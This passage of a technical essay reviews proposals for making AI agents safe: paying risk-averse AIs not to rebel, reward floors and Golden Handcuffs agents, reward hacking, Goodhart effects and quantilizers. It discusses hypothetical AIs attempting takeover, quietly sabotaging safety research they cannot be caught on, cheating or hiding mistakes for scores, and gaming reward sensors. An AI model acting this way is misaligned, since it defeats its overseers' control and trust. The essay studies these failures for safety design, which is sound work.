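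Forethought recommends paying far more than the minimum, partly because developers may misjudge how much the AI trusts them. It also recommends paying each running copy of a model separately, because a copy may not care about money that goes to the others.

The developers can also pay the AI for particular tasks. Suppose a piece of safety research would reduce the AI's chance of successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. An AI that values all resources equally would want almost 2% of the universe to do this work, while the example AI would do it for $1.99.

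According to Forethought, an AI that is nearly satisfied with $394 would not necessarily stop working once it has the money. Its utility function determines which gambles it accepts, and even if the curve is flat, the AI may work just as hard for the next dollar. People with plenty of money often work less because they dislike the effort, but developers may be able to avoid giving AIs that dislike.

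### When payment is not enough

The proposal depends on the AI thinking that payment is more likely than successful rebellion. If it estimates a 99.9% chance of taking over and a 99% chance that the developers will pay, no sum will persuade it to cooperate. Forethought accepts this limit and expects payments to work mainly on less powerful AIs. In return for payment, those AIs could reveal that they have unintended goals or help to align more powerful successors. The AI's estimates may also be wrong in a situation unlike its training, and it will rebel if it wrongly believes it is almost certain to succeed.

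A very risk-averse AI may prefer petty theft to honest work. Forethought gives the example of an AI that can either cooperate, for a 51% chance of $394, or try to steal $10, with a 99% chance of success. With a risk aversion of α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing only 0.09. If α is above about 0.072, the AI steals the $10. Even the AI with α = 0.01 would steal if it could get $73 with the same chance of success, because the theft would have an expected utility of 0.513. Raising the wage would not prevent this, because a 51% chance of payment can never have an expected utility above 0.51, so the developers would have to make the AI more confident that they will pay.

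This utility function has a ceiling but no floor, which causes a different problem. Forethought illustrates it with an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones. Its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01s), where s is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. An outcome with 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones has a utility of about −485 million. The AI would therefore give up a near-certain gain of blue paperclips, however large, to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome.

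Such an AI might attempt a takeover to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that 2,000 red paperclips will appear, and that a successful rebellion would prevent this. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success then reduces the risk to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the risk stays at 20%, but it has a 51% chance of receiving $394, which it can use to make 394 blue paperclips. There is then a 9.8% chance of a catastrophe with no blue paperclips and a 10.2% chance of one with 394. On this utility curve, the blue paperclips remove just over 98% of the loss, so cooperating is about as bad as a 9.998% risk of the full catastrophe. This is slightly less than the 10% risk from rebelling, so the AI cooperates.

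This result depends on the AI being able to spend its pay usefully during a catastrophe. If it couldn't, it would compare a 20% risk with a 10% risk and rebel. How sure it is of receiving and spending its pay also determines which instructions it will follow. According to Forethought, an AI that is 90% sure will follow instructions that make the catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. To follow an instruction that makes it 1,000 times as likely, the AI has to be more than 99.9% sure.

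The lack of a floor also exposes the AI to threats. An adversary could threaten to make 2,000 red paperclips unless the AI helps with a coup. If the AI believes that refusing raises the chance that the paperclips are made by even one in 100 million, refusing lowers its expected utility by about 4.9 units. No wage can make up for that, since raising its wealth from nothing to any amount adds at most 1 unit.

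Developers have some advantages over such an adversary. The message might be one of their tests, and they can usually see what the AI does much more clearly than an outsider. If the adversary can't tell whether the AI has obeyed, obeying may do little to prevent the threatened harm. Developers could also promise extra pay to an AI that reports a threat, but this helps only if the AI could still spend the money usefully after the adversary had carried out the threat. An AI that cares only about its own bank balance is less exposed to threats because the balance can't fall below zero, so its utility has a floor.

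Taking over would also make the future more predictable, which could appeal to a risk-averse AI, but Forethought finds that this matters little. In an example where a successful takeover yields 1,000 extra paperclips, even extreme uncertainty about the future raises the required payment only from 392.95 to 393.18 paperclips' worth of resources.

### Satisfying cheap preferences

Developers may not need to train risk aversion into an AI if its unintended preferences are already easy to satisfy. For example, training on scores might produce an AI that wants high scores for their own sake. If it can get them only by doing well on every task, it has a reason to cheat, hide its mistakes or eventually seize control of the scoring. Developers could remove most of that reason by giving it a high score whenever they do not catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work.

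Developers could find out what an AI wants, and how much of it is enough, by offering it choices between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. If it refuses to exchange a guaranteed score of 1 for any gamble with more than a 1% chance of a 0, then a score of 1 nearly satisfies it. Such an AI would attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was at least about 0.99 times the chance that the developers would keep a promise to give it that score. If it thought they were 95% likely to keep the promise, it would need about a 94% chance of success. If they offered only half of what it wanted, about 48% would be enough.

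Satisfying such a preference may also improve work that developers cannot easily check. An AI that wants to help but also wants a high score may produce safety research that looks good to a grader without being right. If it is already sure of a high score, it can concentrate on getting the research right.

The proposal has several drawbacks. The desire for a high score may keep the AI working after its code has failed the tests ten times, so satisfying that desire could make it give up sooner. Further training could restore its persistence but might also make the AI harder to satisfy. The AI may hide its preferences because it expects the developers to disapprove or doubts they will keep their promise. Once an AI is so powerful that a takeover would almost certainly succeed, the promise of a high score no longer restrains it.

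A more serious problem arises if the AI also has a hidden ambitious goal. Suppose high scores account for 90% of its utility and gaining power for the other 10%, and that it would lose both if it failed. With guaranteed scores it already has 90% of its possible utility, so it attempts an open takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. This restraint doesn't extend to work that nobody can check, because the AI can quietly sabotage that work without risking its scores. Without the guarantee, it would at least have to make the work look good to earn its score, so the guarantee weakens an incentive that competes with the hidden goal in the research where developers most need the AI's honest help.

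## Why the bottom of the scale matters more than the top

A lower bound on utility can make an agent more willing to gamble because it limits what the agent could lose, whereas an upper bound can make the same agent refuse a gamble because it limits what the agent could win. If the lowest possible reward is 0 and an ordinary failure already earns 0, a catastrophe can't be penalized any more than that failure.

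Suppose the delivery robot receives a reward of 0.9 per step for keeping to the corridors. With γ = 0.99, this safe route has a value of 90. A shortcut through a chemical store gives a reward of 1 per step, for a value of 100, but carries a one-off 5% chance of a catastrophic fire. If the robot receives 0 forever after a fire, the shortcut has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the robot takes it. It would do the same if the 5% risk were of a permanent stall, because a fire and a stall both score 0.

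Now suppose the robot receives −L at every step after a fire. The shortcut is then worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100L = 95 − 5L

The robot refuses the shortcut once L exceeds 1. More generally, if the chance of a fire is p, the shortcut is worth 100 − 100p(L + 1), so the robot takes it whenever p is below 0.1/(L + 1). With a floor of 0, it accepts any risk below 10%, but with L = 99, only risks below 0.1%.

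A lower ceiling can also deter the robot from taking the shortcut. If the designers cap rewards at 0.9, the shortcut is worth only 85.5 and the robot stays in the corridors. This works only because safe work already earns the maximum. If safe work earned 0.8 per step, it would be worth 80 and the robot would take the capped shortcut. A low enough floor deters the robot however much safe work earns.

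The penalty also has to last or be very large. If the robot receives a single penalty after a fire and nothing more, that penalty must exceed 100 to make the shortcut worth less than 90. Clipping rewards at −1 would reduce a single penalty of 1,000 to 1, leaving the shortcut worth 94.95.

A floor on reward affects how agents learn as well as what they choose. Many learning algorithms try every action at least once. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a thousand bad trials lose at most 1,000 in total reward, which hardly matters over a million decisions. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) points out that bounding rewards this way amounts to assuming that the agent can recover from any error.

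One paper studies an agent that can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or act, for a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit. The reward for acting changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always chooses to act on its first decision can have an infinite expected loss. The paper's cautious algorithm acts only in a region around familiar situations, and stops where the evidence shows that acting is harmful. If situations keep coming from the same distribution, its average loss per decision tends to zero. If every situation is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee this, because the agent could learn whether acting is worthwhile only by risking a catastrophe.

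### How large a penalty has to be

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) calculate a sufficient penalty for unsafe states in a deterministic environment. Ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. Designers list the unsafe states, and an agent that enters one receives −C at every step from then on. Some states that are not on the list make an unsafe state inevitable, such as when a car is going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. Thomas and colleagues assume that an agent in such a state reaches an unsafe one within H steps.

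An action that leads to an inevitable catastrophe earns at most r_max for H steps and −C after that. An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min for ever. After multiplying both values by 1 − γ, the safe option is better if

r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ < r_min

which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The sufficient penalty C grows with the reward range and exponentially with the delay before the catastrophe. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if the catastrophe follows within 10 steps, 1.7 if within 100, and about 23,000 if it can take 1,000.

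When outcomes are certain, a minimum reward of 0 can be enough to deter an agent from causing a catastrophe. If safe work always earns a reward of at least 0.1, the agent gains nothing by accepting a guaranteed catastrophe in exchange for ten steps at the maximum reward. The shortcut through the chemical store needs a negative score because it might not cause a fire.

In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to worlds with chance. If the safe option has a chance p of ending in catastrophe, and the dangerous one has a chance of at least q within H steps, the main condition becomes

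C > [r_max(1 − qγᴴ) − (1 − p)r_min] / (qγᴴ − p)

This works only if qγᴴ is larger than p. For the shortcut, q = 0.05, p = 0, H = 0 and r_min = 0.9, so C must exceed 1, as before. If the corridors had a 1% risk, C would have to exceed 1.475, and with a 4% risk it would have to exceed 8.6. If the corridors were as risky as the shortcut, no penalty would make the robot prefer them, because any penalty would lower the values of both routes equally.

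In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove that some finite penalty is always enough for safety in deterministic systems, and that larger penalties do not change the best safe behaviour. But designers often cannot compute the smallest sufficient penalty, and in practice a very large one can make an agent explore poorly. In Thomas and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, a larger penalty led to substantially fewer safety violations but slower learning. *ROSARL* (2023) describes an agent that estimates the penalty from the rewards and values it has met so far. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that when training also rewards an agent for keeping its actions random, a large enough penalty makes the agent safe to within any chosen tolerance, though not completely.

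These results are hard to apply under distribution shift. Thomas and colleagues give a guarantee for an agent with an imperfect model of the world, but the model must predict a set of outcomes that always includes the true one, and the agent must plan for the worst of them. Far from the training data, that set may have to be so large that no action meets the guarantee's conditions. Designers also have to list the unsafe states in advance, and a new environment may contain dangers that nobody thought of.

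### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent that treats novelty as a sign of danger. Its true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it believes a reward of −L is possible. With experience, it becomes confident that familiar courses of action will keep yielding high rewards. It cannot rule out −L in situations it has never met, and since it already expects high rewards, those situations could lower its reward far more than they could raise it.

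The agent is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could simulate. An environment that takes n bits to describe gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler environments count for more. The agent updates these weights as it observes the world and chooses the action with the highest expected value. Ebtekar and Cohen multiply values by 1 − γ, which keeps the results between −L and 1 whatever the horizon.

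If the best value the agent can expect falls to −1 or below, it hands control for that step to a mentor, which can be a human or a trusted AI policy. If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so a mentor takes over by the time p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, that threshold is 0.2%.

A robot with L = 999 would refuse the shortcut if it estimated the risk of a fire to be above 0.01%, but it would keep working in the corridors by itself. It would call a mentor only if every available action seemed to carry a risk of about 0.2% or more.

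The agent also learns from mentors at random times, so it doesn't have to explore on its own. At step t, it starts following a randomly chosen mentor with probability t^(−1/3) and continues for ln t / (6(1−γ)) steps. The share of time under mentors slowly shrinks towards zero. With γ = 0.99, mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time after a million steps, 26% after a billion and 4% after a trillion.

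Ebtekar and Cohen prove one guarantee about performance and one about safety. For performance, they compare the agent's value at each step with that of the best mentor, leaving out mentors the agent very rarely follows. The squared shortfalls over the first T steps add up to about T^(2/3), apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, so the average squared shortfall tends to zero. The number of steps on which the agent falls short by more than any fixed amount also grows roughly as T^(2/3). Regret usually means the sum of the unsquared shortfalls, which the theorem allows to grow as fast as about T^(5/6).

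The safety guarantee covers events that a program can recognise from the history of actions, observations and rewards. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that can check whether the event has just happened. If

L ≥ 2^(K + c)

where c is a constant that does not depend on the event, the agent never triggers the event unless a mentor has done so before.

The proof relies on a prior broad enough that, for every such event, the agent considers a world that behaves exactly like the real one until the event happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. Describing this world takes only about K bits more than describing the real one, so its weight is at least roughly 2^(−K) times the real world's. No observation can count against it until the event has happened. If L is large enough, this possibility alone pushes the value of triggering the event below −1, so the agent chooses something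 else or defers to a mentor.

For example, if no mentor has ever driven the robot into a lift, a robot with a large enough L will not be the first to do so, even though nobody has told it that lifts are dangerous. The mentors only have to know a safe action, not recognise every dangerous one.

### Squeezing the true rewards into a narrow band

Ebtekar and Cohen describe a second way to build the same agent. The agent believes that any reward between 0 and 1 is possible, but the designers squeeze the true rewards into the band from 1 − δ to 1. Now replace every reward r with

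(r − 1)/δ + 1

Replacing each reward r with 1 − (1 − r)/δ leaves 1 unchanged, moves 1 − δ to 0 and moves 0 to 1 − 1/δ, which equals −L if L = 1/δ − 1. Because this rescaling is linear and the task never ends, the agent prefers the same actions as before. For δ = 0.001, L is 999, and the agent calls a mentor when its value on the squeezed scale falls to 0.998.

The narrow band makes the agent cautious only because it still believes much lower rewards are possible. If the designers squeezed the rewards into the band from 0.999 to 1 and also built the agent to rule out anything lower, they would only have rescaled the rewards, and the robot would again accept a risk of up to 10% to use the shortcut.

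### An earlier pessimistic agent

An agent can still be cautious when its rewards have a floor of 0. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that considers only rewards between 0 and 1. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. The true rewards always stay above some positive minimum, so the agent calls a mentor if its worst-case expected reward is 0. It also calls the mentor at random times, and more often when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than the agent would.

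This agent treats known risks differently from unknown ones. If all its models agree that the shortcut has a 5% chance of causing a fire, the shortcut's worst-case value is still 95, so the agent takes it. But suppose the agent assigns a 95% probability to the shortcut being safe and 5% to it always causing a fire. If β is at least 0.95, the agent takes the pessimistic model into account, gives the shortcut a value of 0 and stays in the corridors. In both cases, the Golden Handcuffs agent values the shortcut at 95 − 5L (before multiplying by 1 − γ), so it can avoid known risks too if L is large enough.

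Cohen and Hutter also prove that their agent probably won't be the first to cause an unprecedented event. The probability that it will be is at most (1 − β)/(kw), where w is the prior weight of the true world and k depends on the event. If w is one in a million and k is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻¹¹. Ebtekar and Cohen's condition on L does not depend on w, and their guarantee holds with certainty. Ebtekar and Cohen also show how fast their agent catches up with its mentors, while Cohen and Hutter show only that theirs eventually does.

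The earlier agent does more than copy its mentor, even though it is pessimistic. In one example, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

### Limits of the Golden Handcuffs agent

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly, because its prior covers every program. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate it, but they have not tested this. The safety guarantee also covers only events that are simple enough for the chosen L. Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the L required. An event that takes 100 bits to describe would require an L of about 10³⁰ times 2ᶜ.

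The guarantee depends on the mentors, because any catastrophe a mentor causes gives the agent a precedent for it. The mentors must stay safe even when they take over in a situation that other policies created. The agent also avoids good events without precedent. If no mentor can reach a certain level of performance, and a short program can recognise that level, the agent will not be the first to reach it.

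Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. The safety guarantee would rule out building such a successor if doing so counted as a simple event and no mentor had ever done it. But a mentor who writes software for the agent's tasks might set a precedent.

### A wider range with less risk

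The degradation bounds grow with the range of possible values, so lowering the floor makes them worse. It also makes the Golden Handcuffs agent more cautious. Both effects appear in the shortcut example:

| L | Range of possible values | Largest risk of fire the robot accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 999 | 100,000 | 0.01% |

Multiplying the range by the accepted risk always gives 10, which is how much more the shortcut is worth than safe work if nothing goes wrong. Lowering the floor raises the worst possible loss, but it reduces the risk the robot will accept by the same factor. The degradation bounds do not show this second effect because they hold the policy fixed.

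With a fixed policy, a lower floor can make the measured loss larger without making the robot more dangerous. Suppose the risk of a fire is 0.5% in training, so robots with L = 0 and L = 9 both use the shortcut. After training, someone moves the chemicals and the risk rises to 5%. The value of the shortcut falls from 99.5 to 95 for the robot with L = 0, and from 95 to 50 for the robot with L = 9. The loss is ten times as large for the robot with L = 9, but the two robots cause fires equally often.

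The low floor does not help here because the robot with L = 9 still believes the risk is 0.5%. If it knew the risk was 5%, it would go back to the corridors, while the robot with L = 0 would keep using the shortcut. A low floor therefore protects people only from dangers the agent considers when it chooses. The Golden Handcuffs agent considers far more dangers because its prior includes worlds in which almost any simple new event leads to disaster.

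This caution weakens the performance guarantee. One term in the bound on squared shortfalls is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), where T is the number of steps. Since the shortfall at any step is at most 1, this term alone makes the bound uninformative until T exceeds 216(L + 1)⁶, which is about 200 million steps for L = 9 and 2 × 10²⁰ for L = 999. The agent may do better than the bound guarantees. It may also need more help as L grows, because the limit on the expected number of times it calls a mentor for safety is proportional to L. With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and a true world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this limit is about 69 million calls.

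A wide range also makes the agent harder to approximate. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) considers an agent that replaces the ideal predictions with learned ones. If the total variation distance between the learned and ideal predictions is at most b for every policy the agent considers, its estimate of the best achievable value can be wrong by as much as (L + 1)b. To be sure of calling a mentor whenever the ideal agent would, it has to raise its threshold from −1 to −1 + (L + 1)b. With L = 999 and b = 0.002, the threshold rises to 1, the highest possible value, so the agent hands every decision to a mentor.

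Suwandi notes that this does not show that a larger L makes a real agent less safe, because L also changes the agent's values and possibly its choice of policy. A learned agent can be unsafe even if it calls a mentor at the same times as the ideal agent. If two actions seem almost equally good, a tiny prediction error can make it choose a different one from the ideal agent, and that action may be the one that fails in the real world.

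Prediction errors can also be largest in the unfamiliar situations that the handcuffs are meant to handle. If a situation came up once in 10,000 training episodes, Suwandi's limit on the total variation distance can be 100 times as large there as it is from the start of an episode. The limit gives no guarantee for a situation that never came up in training.

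## When the reward is only a stand-in for what people want

In the lobby where phones log deliveries too early, the delivery robot loses no reward, so the degradation bounds miss its failure. Let r be the proxy reward at a step, u the true utility on the same scale, and e = r − u the error, which is the amount by which the reward overstates what people get. Discounted sums add up term by term, so for any change in the world or the policy

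loss of true utility = loss of reward + growth in error

The degradation bounds cap only the first term on the right. In training, every logged delivery is real, so the error is 0. In the lobby, the robot earns 1 per step without delivering anything, so with γ = 0.99 the error grows to 100, and true utility falls by 100.

A bound on lost reward therefore limits the loss in true utility only if the growth in error also has a limit. If the error always lies between −ε and ε, in both old and new situations, its discounted sum can grow by at most 2ε/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this adds 2 to any bound on lost reward, so a robot whose stalls last five steps could lose at most 6.9 in true utility.

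A narrow reward range does not provide this cap, because it does not limit u. If the robot waiting in the lobby also blocks a fire exit, and the true utility is −1,000 per step, the robot still receives a reward of 1 per step, but the total loss of true utility is 100,100.

The same cap on the error would also limit the loss from fully optimising the proxy. In the comments on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about a paper of the same name, one reader notes that the best policy for the proxy would then lose at most 2ε/(1−γ) in true utility compared with the best policy for true utility. The reader calls this bound horrible, but with rewards between 0 and 1 it is only 2ε times the largest possible value. The assumption that the error is capped is harder to justify.

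Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. John Wentworth, another commenter, argues that in the standard examples the proxy is not even roughly right outside a certain range of conditions. When the British offered a bounty for dead snakes, people started farming snakes. Before the farms opened, anyone comparing the bounties paid with the number of wild snakes killed would have found a small ε.

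The paper behind the post instead caps the angle between the two reward functions, treating each as a vector with one entry per state-action pair. Its algorithm stops training once the reward under some function within that angle of the stand-in might start to fall. Designers still have to know the angle, and stopping early can lose a lot of reward, according to the post.

### Rewards that are wrong within their limits

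In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study reward errors that stay within the reward's bounds. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 while the true reward is 0. They consider the assumption that the two rewards differ by at most ε, but note that all their examples violate it.

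Without assumptions about which rewards are corrupt, no agent can do well. The robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the shower's or the one for baking cakes. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy then has at least half the worst possible regret, where regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy.

The problem is much easier if only a limited number of states are corrupt, high rewards are plentiful, and the agent can never get stuck. Even then, in some problems an agent that maximises observed reward loses 1 − 1/|S| per step in the long run, where |S| is the number of states. With 100 states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can do just as badly, because it has no way to learn which states are corrupt.

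Giving the agent more information about the reward helps where narrowing the reward's range would not. If the robot can ask someone in the kitchen what showering is worth, it no longer has to rely only on the faulty sensor in the shower. If at most q states give corrupt readings and the agent can check each state's reward from more than 2q states, the majority reading is always right, and the agent's average regret falls to zero.

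### When the error has a known range

Suppose designers do know the range of the error over a whole answer or episode. By the range inequality, the mean error can grow by at most that range times the total variation distance between the outcomes of the old and new policies. Engineers who train language models usually track the KL divergence from the starting policy instead. Pinsker's inequality, the conversion behind the penalty for smoother policies, relates the two:

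TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P, Q)/2)

To prove it, let A be the set of outcomes that are more likely under P than under Q, and let p and q be its probabilities under the two. The total variation distance is then p − q. Recording only whether A happened cannot increase the KL divergence, so it is enough to show that

p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)) ≥ 2(p − q)²

Both sides are zero when q = p. The derivative with respect to q of the left side minus the right side is (q − p) × [1/(q(1−q)) − 4]. Since q(1−q) never exceeds ¼, the bracketed term is never negative. The difference therefore falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards, so it never drops below zero.

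An error with range 1 can thus grow by at most 0.1 when the new policy is 0.02 nats from the old one, and by at most 0.5 at 0.5 nats. At 2 nats the bound is 1, which rules nothing out because an error with range 1 can't grow by more than that anyway. These divergences are for whole answers, so a model that moves by 0.004 nats per token reaches 2 nats in 500 tokens. Picking the higher-scoring of two answers can produce a divergence of 0.19 nats, for a bound of 0.31. Picking the best of 16 can produce 1.8 nats, for a bound of 0.96.

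The inequality cannot guarantee an improvement if the reward and the error both have range 1. At a distance where the error can grow by 0.1, the reward can rise by at most 0.1, so in the worst case the error cancels the gain. Designers need the error to have a smaller range than the reward.

Like the earlier limit on dangerous answers, the bound depends on the starting model, which may already have a large error on unfamiliar prompts.

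The range also has to include rare disasters. Suppose training raises the chance of a disastrous answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. That change is a KL divergence of only about 0.006 nats. If the disaster has a true utility of −1 million, expected utility falls from about −1 to about −1,000.

### Small average errors

A learned reward can be accurate on average and still produce a bad policy. Suppose the starting model gives good answers, worth 0.5, except for one in a million that is worthless, with a true utility of 0. The reward model scores the good answers correctly but gives the worthless one a 1. All scores lie between 0 and 1, and the mean squared error on the starting model's answers is one in a million. Yet the policy that maximizes this learned reward, with a KL penalty of strength β = 0.02, multiplies the odds of the worthless answer by e²⁵, about 72 billion, and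 so gives that answer almost every time.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a bound that accounts for this. In the notation used here,

regret ≤ (1/2β) × C × (variance of the error on the labelled answers)

Regret here includes the KL penalty. The coverage factor C is the largest factor by which any answer can be more likely after training than it was in the labelled sample. The maximum runs over the policies for the learned reward, the true reward and every mixture of the two. In the example, labels from the starting model give a C of about a million. This large C cancels the one-in-a-million variance and leaves a bound of 25, which is far more than the reward range.

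One experiment tested this problem on trivia questions, where a user first states a wrong answer and the model can give either that answer or the correct one. The starting model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. A second model, acting as judge, rewarded agreement with the user. The best policy for the judge's scores at β = 0.25 gave the wrong answer 37.7% of the time.

The experimenters then replaced the judge's scores with true labels wherever they had them. After 256 labels on the starting model's answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because nearly all those answers were correct and they rarely exposed the judge's mistake. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead label answers from a model optimised against the judge, with extra weight on its less likely answers. With 256 of these labels, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

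In a second experiment, models wrote clinical notes from transcripts, and the judge favoured notes that included vital signs. Another model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. When the eight notes came from the model before training, 19.8% of the notes it wrote after training contained three or more invented vital signs, up from 1.6%. When the new method chose the eight notes, the share after training was 1.0%. A language model, rather than physicians, labelled the notes. The argument for choosing notes this way also assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's scores, which designers usually cannot verify.

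Other recent proposals also look for reward errors in the behaviour that optimisation produces. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a learned reward by the true reward of the policy it produces, instead of by prediction error on reference data. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) collects feedback on the behaviour of both a reference policy and the policy trained on the current proxy, and bounds the total regret if the reward is linear in known features. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model so that it stops overrating unfamiliar answers. Training on this model worked without a KL penalty, while training on the ordinary reward model went much worse without one.

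### Errors without a limit

A small KL divergence may not limit the error at all when the error has no known range. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, meaning errors whose chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−cx).

The proof moves a little probability beyond a high threshold. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, so its mean is 1.5. The table shows what happens as the threshold rises. Its last column gives the Rényi divergence, an alternative to KL that penalises large changes in probability more heavily.

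| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, before | Chance, after | Rise in mean error | KL divergence (nats) | Rényi divergence, order 2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01% | 150 | 0.003 | 23.0 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.0001% | 1,500 | 0.00005 | 34.5 |

The mean error grows a hundredfold while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. This cannot happen if the error has a light tail. For example, if the error exceeded x with probability e^(−x), moving 1% of the probability beyond 1,000 would raise the mean by 10, but the KL divergence would be 9.9 nats.

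Kwa and colleagues call the resulting failure catastrophic Goodhart. The proxy reward rises without limit, but true utility ends up no higher than the starting model's, provided true utility has a light tail. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation brings no benefit, which is a milder outcome than the blocked fire exit. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training under an ordinary KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence.

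If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no ceiling, weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. Independence matters a great deal here. Suppose true utility follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero except for answers with a utility between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of utility, but the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers with lucky errors. Selecting for ever higher scores then brings utility to only about 1. (The paper gives a limit of 0, but such a light-tailed error favours the upper end of the middling range.)

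To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model scores that were roughly normally distributed. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were also roughly normally distributed, but Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

They also searched for strings that Starling overrates. A model that gave the best of these strings 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by about 13.4 nats and raise its mean score by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a model could instead give only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's answers.

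These tests suggest light tails, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. Yet earlier research had found that optimising against reward models eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues infer that the errors probably depend on true utility, so the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback works as well as it does.

Bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the starting model can raise its mean reward by at most 0.1, however heavy the tail of the raw scores. But designers have to bound the reward for each outcome, as Fu and colleagues do with their sigmoid, rather than bound the average. Suppose a model scores 0 on 99% of its answers and 1,000 on the rest. Its mean score is 10, and the sigmoid of 10 is 0.99995. If the designers apply the sigmoid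 to each answer first, the mean is only 0.505. Bounding the average lets the model earn almost the full reward from a few answers that the proxy hugely overrates, while the KL penalty pulls the rest of its behaviour back to where it started.

Bounding the reward for each outcome guards against scores that are far too high, but it does not help if an answer that does enormous damage gets an ordinary score, such as 0.6. Kwa and colleagues add that clipping can itself introduce an error, as it did when the robot left the urgent medicine at the depot.

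Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, leave the reward unbounded and replace the KL divergence. The Rényi divergence of order α is

ln(mean of (P/Q)^α under Q) / (α − 1)

This divergence approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Limiting it provably caps the rise in proxy reward for many heavy tails, though not for tails as heavy as 1/x³. The cap applies only to proxy reward, so true utility can still fall.

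One experiment made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10 while keeping their signs. As training with a KL penalty moved the policy further from its starting point, its rating by a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the rating generally rose and then levelled off.

### Quantilizers

As α grows without limit, the Rényi divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio P/Q. Capping it ensures that no action is more than a fixed number of times as likely under P as under Q. Jessica Taylor, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had designed an agent with this kind of cap, which she called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

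A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. For any harm c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the trusted distribution

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, gives the factor as 10 for an agent that picks from the top 10% and 100 for the top 1%. The proof doesn't require the reward or the harm to be bounded. If the trusted distribution causes a disaster once in a million actions, a 1% quantilizer causes one no more than once in 10,000, however bad the disaster is. Its KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to guarantee anything. By contrast, the policy that was only 0.006 nats from its starting point made a disaster a thousand times as likely.

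Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the result in terms of proxy reward and true utility. If the proxy never understates true utility and overstates it by at most k on average in human demonstrations, a quantilizer's expected true utility is at least

(its mean proxy reward) − k/q

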